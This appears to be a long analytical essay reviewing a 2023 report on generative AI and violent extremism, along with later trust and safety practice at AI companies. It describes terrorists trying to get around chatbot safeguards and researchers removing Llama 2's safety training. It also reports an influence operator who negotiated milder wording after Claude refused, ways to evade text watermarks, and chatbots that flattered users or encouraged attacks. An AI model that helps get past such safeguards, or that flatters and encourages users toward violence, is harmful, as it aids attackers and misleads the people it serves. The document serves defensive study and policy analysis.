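Engler's three routes don't include asking a chatbot for help with a physical attack, the use that now worries specialists most. The idea was already known in 2023. A month after Engler's report, the FBI's director said that terrorists had tried to get around safeguards to ask how to build a bomb. GIFCT put attack planning first in its 2025 report and named attacks in New Orleans, Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Pirkkala, Finland, in which the attackers reportedly used AI while planning.

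The number of known cases has grown. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, has found at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 (*"Tell me how to make a bomb"*, 2026). The count is hard to interpret without knowing how many plotters there were and how many people their age routinely use chatbots. Wells had predicted that AI would turn up in more investigations simply because more people were using it, and found that in the public cases up to September 2025 it had provided nothing that was hard to get elsewhere.

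The main evidence against that view comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group with two main factions. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* (2026) reports that both factions were using AI for weapons, tactics, security and reviews of past missions. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) writes that former members said they had started years earlier.

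If they were right, Boko Haram was already using AI while outside researchers were describing adoption as slow. Wells relied on court cases and on what groups publish, neither of which would show a commander consulting a chatbot in the bush. Interviews can reveal such use, but they depend on the memory and honesty of former members, and 27 people from one organisation can't represent jihadists in general. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Juelich acknowledges the research has limitations. It also says that AI may currently help terrorists only with attack planning and troubleshooting.

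Even so, the study counts against a forecast built around online content, though it fits better with the underlying idea that AI makes existing activities easier. Members described AI as a way to do the planning Boko Haram already did, but faster and more accurately. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, likewise expects AI to lower barriers but not to transform terrorism overnight.

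### Safeguards

Engler wrote that there was "no total mitigation" and proposed several partial defences. The first is model safeguards, in which developers use human or AI judgements of a model's answers to train it to refuse harmful requests. An early version of ChatGPT had produced white-supremacist advice when a user told it to imitate 4chan, and the large developers had since made such results harder to get.

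Engler argued that safeguards fail when users can choose a model without them. Older models may stay available after the developer has fixed the new one, and anyone can modify an openly available model. Engler expected such models to become smaller, cheaper and easier to use, and cited Gab, a social network popular with white supremacists, which planned to build AI without hate-speech filters.

This was the report's most accurate forecast. Wells describes how, within a month, researchers with a budget of under $200 had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, and how Gab launched nearly 100 "uncensored" chatbots in February 2024, including one imitating Adolf Hitler that promoted Holocaust denial.

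Engler's report gives less space to failures in mainstream products, which also turned out to matter because extremists may not need to look for an unfiltered model. According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related prompts to 27 models, and a third of them gave answers that it judged helpful to terrorists, according to ICCT. Neither test measures how often real plotters succeed, since investigators who know what they are looking for may get better results than an inexperienced plotter.

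Engler also wanted companies to expand GIFCT's hash database. Despite the warning that AI can produce endless variants, hashes are still useful because most people who share a video just copy it, and a hash catches those copies. For new material, Engler relied on threat intelligence, in which companies and researchers tell one another what extremists are trying. GIFCT was still planning a central hub for this at the end of 2025, and noted that small AI firms rarely take part in joint work.

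The last proposal was to teach the public about synthetic media, since few people can recognise it. This could easily backfire if people learned only that any video might be fake, because they would be more likely to believe a liar who dismisses a real video as fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend. A useful course would also have to explain how to confirm that a video is real.

### Detecting AI-written text

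To show how hard it is to detect AI-written text, Engler cited an OpenAI classifier that identified only 26% of it. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) also reports a 9% false-positive rate, which Engler left out. OpenAI had withdrawn the tool for low accuracy on 20 July 2023, two months before the date on Engler's report.

Suppose that AI wrote 100 out of 1,000 texts. At OpenAI's rates, the classifier would sort them like this:

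| | AI-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 26 | 81 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 74 | 819 | 893 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 26 of the 107 flags, or 24%, would be right. The cause is the low base rate, as with fake accounts. If AI had written half of the texts, 74% of the flags would be right, though the classifier would still miss the same share of AI text. OpenAI measured the classifier's rates on a deliberately difficult set of English texts, so they may not apply to ordinary writing. It also warned that the classifier was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, which rules out most social media posts, and that it did much worse in languages other than English.

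Moderators may not need to know whether a machine wrote a post, because platforms that ban terrorist propaganda ban it regardless of who or what wrote it. Knowing helps mainly with fake accounts, where the deception lies in pretending to be a person.

With watermarking, the developer instead marks the text while the model is writing it. In one design, a secret key sorts the possible next words into two halves, and the model slightly favours one of them. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the words from the favoured half. An unmarked text of 200 words would contain 130 or more of them by chance less than once in 50,000 times. If a marked text has 130 and the user replaces a third of its words at random, the expected count drops to 120, which unmarked text would reach about once in 350 times. In a 20-word post, 13 words from the favoured half would be almost no evidence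 of a watermark, since unmarked text reaches that count about one time in eight.

Engler doubted that the watermark OpenAI was developing would survive even minor edits, or that OpenAI could add it without making the text worse. The doubt about edits was somewhat too strong for long texts and about right for short ones. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and warns that thorough rewriting or translation weakens the watermark.

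Better statistics can't make watermarking reliable for open models, because whoever runs the model can switch the watermark off. In 2026 a watermark can still provide good evidence that a particular company's model wrote a long, lightly edited text. An extremist who wants to avoid the watermark can use another model, and the absence of a watermark is no evidence that a person wrote the text.

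## From social platforms to AI models, 2024 to 2026

Four months after the report on extremism, Engler and Numa Dhamani, a specialist in natural language processing, published the first edition of *Introduction to Generative AI* (2024), a book for readers with no technical experience. It explains how language models work and how to get accurate answers from them. According to the publisher, it also covers the technology's effects on society and how to handle misuse and security threats.

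Dhamani and Engler's *Introduction to Generative AI, Second Edition* came out in December 2025 and runs to 480 pages, up from 336 in the first edition. The publisher calls it completely revised, and its description now includes reasoning models and AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The fifth chapter is "Misuse and adversarial attacks: Challenges and responsible testing". Other chapters cover privacy and safety controls, agents and the social role of chatbots.

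The book's supporters changed along with Engler's career. Daniel Rogers of GDI praised the first edition, and its foreword is by Sahar Massachi, co-founder of the Integrity Institute, an association of trust and safety professionals. Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, praised the second edition, but Engler works at Microsoft AI, so his praise is hardly independent.

The chapter titles show which subjects Dhamani and Engler group together, but not what they conclude about disinformation or safeguards. Other people made the arguments below about applying trust and safety methods from social networks to AI models.

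### Methods that carry over

Like a social network, a chatbot company starts with written rules about what people may do with its product. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) lists such policies alongside classifiers, changes to the models and the closing of abusive accounts. Besides enforcing these rules on users, AI developers can train the model to follow them.

Classifiers work much as they do for spam, except that they can score both the user's request and the model's answer. Adversarial testing changes more, because testers at an AI company try to make the model write a forbidden post, while those at a social network look for ways to get one past the filters. If the model writes the post, developers can retrain it before release.

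Monitoring still depends on behaviour over time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes looking for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". In one case from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), users asked ChatGPT for comic strips about rising electricity prices, based on reporting in a legitimate regional newspaper. A teacher could make the same request, but these users wrote in Simplified Chinese, wanted posts in the voices of Americans and hid their location. They also used ChatGPT to work on internal reports about how to keep social media accounts from being caught.

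Incident response carries over from social platforms to AI models almost unchanged. When Anthropic's investigators confirm an operation, they ban the accounts, try to identify the organisation behind them and use what they learned to build new automated detection, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). They also pass leads to other companies. In one case they traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency. The most useful lead was a hosting identifier that all the sites shared, which other companies could search for without seeing any prompts.

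### What is different about a chatbot

Unlike a social network, where users write the offending posts, a chatbot provider can refuse to generate them. But a refusal doesn't necessarily stop the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The operators also used Chinese models that ran on their own computers, where no outside provider could refuse requests or monitor use.

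Other users bargain when a model refuses a request. When Claude, Anthropic's model, refused parts of an election-manipulation project in Malaysia, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. A filter that judges each request separately is poorly suited to this tactic.

Harm in a private conversation is also harder to find. Other people can report a public post, but the only person who sees a chat may be a user who is enjoying it. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025), Ravi Iyer, who used to work on moderation at Meta, pointed out that a person who kept getting questions about bomb-making would become alarmed and tell someone, but that chatbots don't.

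Iyer wants companies to measure harm by asking users about it, because counts of rule violations miss too much. The comment "Nice sweater" breaks no rule against bullying, but the person it is aimed at may know it is an insult. Surveys would work less well for a chatbot that flatters someone into a bad decision, since that person may report being very satisfied.

Anthropic can see people plan a campaign and write its material but can't follow it once the material is live, which is usually the only stage a social network sees. OpenAI found users drafting emails that invited American officials to paid consultations, a common way to recruit spies, but couldn't tell whether anyone had sent them. These gaps make tips between companies more valuable. OpenAI began investigating one Russian operation in Africa after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic found another through researchers who track the Wagner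 Group, a Russian mercenary organisation.

### What influence operators did, and who saw it

The companies' threat reports describe how operators used the models. According to AiNews' *Anthropic Details Misuse of Claude AI in Influence and Fraud Campaigns*, Anthropic described in March 2025 a paid service in which Claude wrote posts and made tactical decisions for over 100 bot accounts. The ten cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) included covert influence attempts and comment spam. By 2026, operators were using models to write software for managing fake accounts, translate articles, invent journalists and draft employment contracts that required political loyalty.

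OpenAI and Anthropic describe reach using the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One is activity that stays on one platform and within the community where it started. Category Two is activity on several platforms with no real audience beyond the operation's own accounts. In Category Three the material shows signs of reaching real communities on several platforms, and in Category Four it gets into mainstream media. The table includes a campaign from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), which promoted a supposed think tank.

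| Operation | Main use of the model | Measured reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| French agency's fake news sites (Anthropic) | Writing and rewriting articles, at least 8,913 in all | Little observable engagement | Two |
| Malaysian election platform (Anthropic) | Software for targeting voters and running about 1,000 fake accounts | Millions of views by the operator's own count, unverified | Two |
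| Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Scripts, posts and staff management | Daily FM broadcasts | Four |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader held in Argentina (OpenAI) | Articles and comments | Single-digit engagement on typical Facebook posts, some articles on news sites | Low Four |
| Content for Rybar, a Russian network (OpenAI) | Posts and comments in several languages | 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch | High Three |
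| Posts on US data centres and tariffs (OpenAI) | Comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | One |
| Supposed think tank (OpenAI) | Promotional posts | Few views, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low Three |

The category does not reliably indicate audience size. The Argentine campaign ranks above Rybar because a few of its articles appeared on news sites, even though Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The scale describes how far material spreads, and even a large audience may not believe it.

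The Rybar tweets are the closest thing to an experiment in these reports. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. An account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one with 827 followers got 57. OpenAI concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI. The numbers support that, but the larger account also got between three and four times as many views per follower, so the wording, timing or X's recommendations may have mattered too.

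View counts can themselves be manipulated. The Malaysian platform let users choose how many artificial views a target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the prime minister's account.

Anthropic found that most of the content drew little or no authentic engagement. State media had the widest real audiences, and they had those already. Google reached a similar conclusion about Gemini in May 2026. It had not found the material that influence operators made with Gemini in circulation, and saw no breakthrough in the operators' capabilities. Much of the deception in the think-tank campaign didn't need AI. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work.

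These cases support Engler's 2023 argument that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce. They give much less support to the fear that cheaper propaganda changes more minds. But companies choose which cases to publish, and they can't see operators who run open models themselves. Anthropic's bans also stopped several campaigns before they found an audience, which partly explains their low reach.

Some operations don't need an audience. A contractor who sells articles or fake views can make money even if they persuade no one. The Chinese user described sending thousands of false reports against a critic's X account to get it restricted. OpenAI couldn't confirm the reports, but the account was under restriction in November 2025. In another of Anthropic's cases, operators cloned an activist's account and used it to talk to the activist's contacts inside Iran, and a few successful conversations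 like these could do more damage than thousands of unread articles.

Scams show the same advantage of conversation over posting. A group probably in Cambodia bought social media ads aimed at Indonesian men. The ads led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, where human workers used ChatGPT to extract money. The scammers' own messages suggest hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify these figures. Even in this case, OpenAI judged that the targeted advertising was an important part of the scam's success.

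### Persuasion experiments

Experiments show that AI can change people's minds in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared people who talked to a model that was trying to persuade them with a control group that had no such conversation. Participants rated their agreement with statements on British politics before and after. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 percentage points further than a fixed message written by AI, an advantage of 41%. That implies a shift of about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

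In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, comparing AI with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses.

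The AI's advantage most likely comes from supplying more information faster. After practising against it with a coaching tool, experts could match a version of the AI limited to human writing speed and message length. A model has almost no chance to use this advantage in a short comment under a news story, which may help explain why online campaigns have been so weak despite such impressive laboratory results.

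*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes. But participants in such experiments have agreed to read and reply, whereas an influence operator first has to get a stranger's attention.

### Gains for attackers and defenders

People who work in trust and safety see gains from generative AI for both attackers and defenders. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues held five six-hour workshops with 43 experts between March 2024 and January 2025. Each workshop covered one field: child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams or violent extremism.

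The experts thought attackers gained speed, volume and the ability to work in languages they don't speak. Attackers also need less skill, so people who could never have edited a convincing photograph can now make fake nude images of a classmate. One child safety expert described workloads growing by up to a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stayed flat. Volume is a serious harm in itself in that field, because staff have to assess each new image and a real child may be in danger, whereas a political article that nobody reads does much less harm.

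The experts hoped defenders could use AI to screen the most traumatic material before a person sees it, review content in languages for which they have no moderators, and guide victims of harassment through complicated reporting forms. Some imagined chatbots that would steer people away from violence. The persuasion experiments give this idea some support, though they dealt with ordinary political opinions and actions rather than plans for violence.

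Some experts also had doubts about automation. One expert on hate speech feared that AI would remove obvious slurs so cheaply that executives would lay off the people who understand coded ones. Another pointed out that new moderators learn by making easy decisions, and would lose that practice if software made all of those decisions.

The study records what experts expected but doesn't measure whether attackers or defenders gained more. Most of Kelley and colleagues work for Google, and the workshops took place in Google offices. The researchers also asked participants to write an optimistic story about AI reducing harm, which may have made their hopes for defence sound stronger than they were. The last workshop was almost two years ago, which is a long time in this field.

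### How far the experience transfers

In the Integrity Institute's *LA-Bound. AI In The News. What Next?*, written just after the Bletchley Park AI summit of November 2023, Massachi made the strongest case that skills from social media safety transfer to AI safety. AI safety, Massachi wrote, "uses the same skills and often literally the same workers" as social media safety. Massachi compared adjusting a model that nobody fully understands, using only a few measurements, to adjusting the ranking of a news feed, and compared searching for conversations that are going badly, while some users try to evade the search, to content moderation.

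The sentence comes from an email to foundations that might fund the institute, so Massachi had a reason to stress the overlap. Still, Engler's move from Twitter to Inflection AI's safety team is consistent with the sentence. David Sullivan, who runs the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, similarly said in the 2025 podcast that some of the people Twitter and other companies laid off had gone on to work on AI.

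Other members of the institute were more cautious. In *Why AI May Make Integrity Jobs Harder*, Mehta, Amos and colleagues argued in 2023 that trust and safety workers could warn AI developers about likely harms, but that employers would have to pay to train these workers in AI instead of just adding to their work. Engler had built machine learning systems for years, so she needed less of this training than a policy writer or content reviewer would.

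Sullivan also said AI companies have three separate groups that don't talk to one another enough. One studies catastrophic risks from the most capable models, another works on bias and accountability, and the third does trust and safety. Their training and concerns differ, which suggests they don't all do the same job. Sullivan thinks companies pay too much attention to models and too little to the products people use, where trust and safety experience is most relevant.

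Iyer partly disagreed, because some faults are better fixed in the model. Further training may stop a model from showing a dangerous ability without removing it, and other people can then bring it back. Flattery may come from training on answers that people say they prefer. A moderator can spot flattering conversations, but banning the user won't correct the model. One of the extremism experts in Kelley's workshops described chatbots that had encouraged users to carry out attacks simply because their makers had designed them to be supportive. Trust and safety work is good preparation for catching people who misuse a model, but less so for cases like these, where the fault is in the model and developers need to change how they train it.
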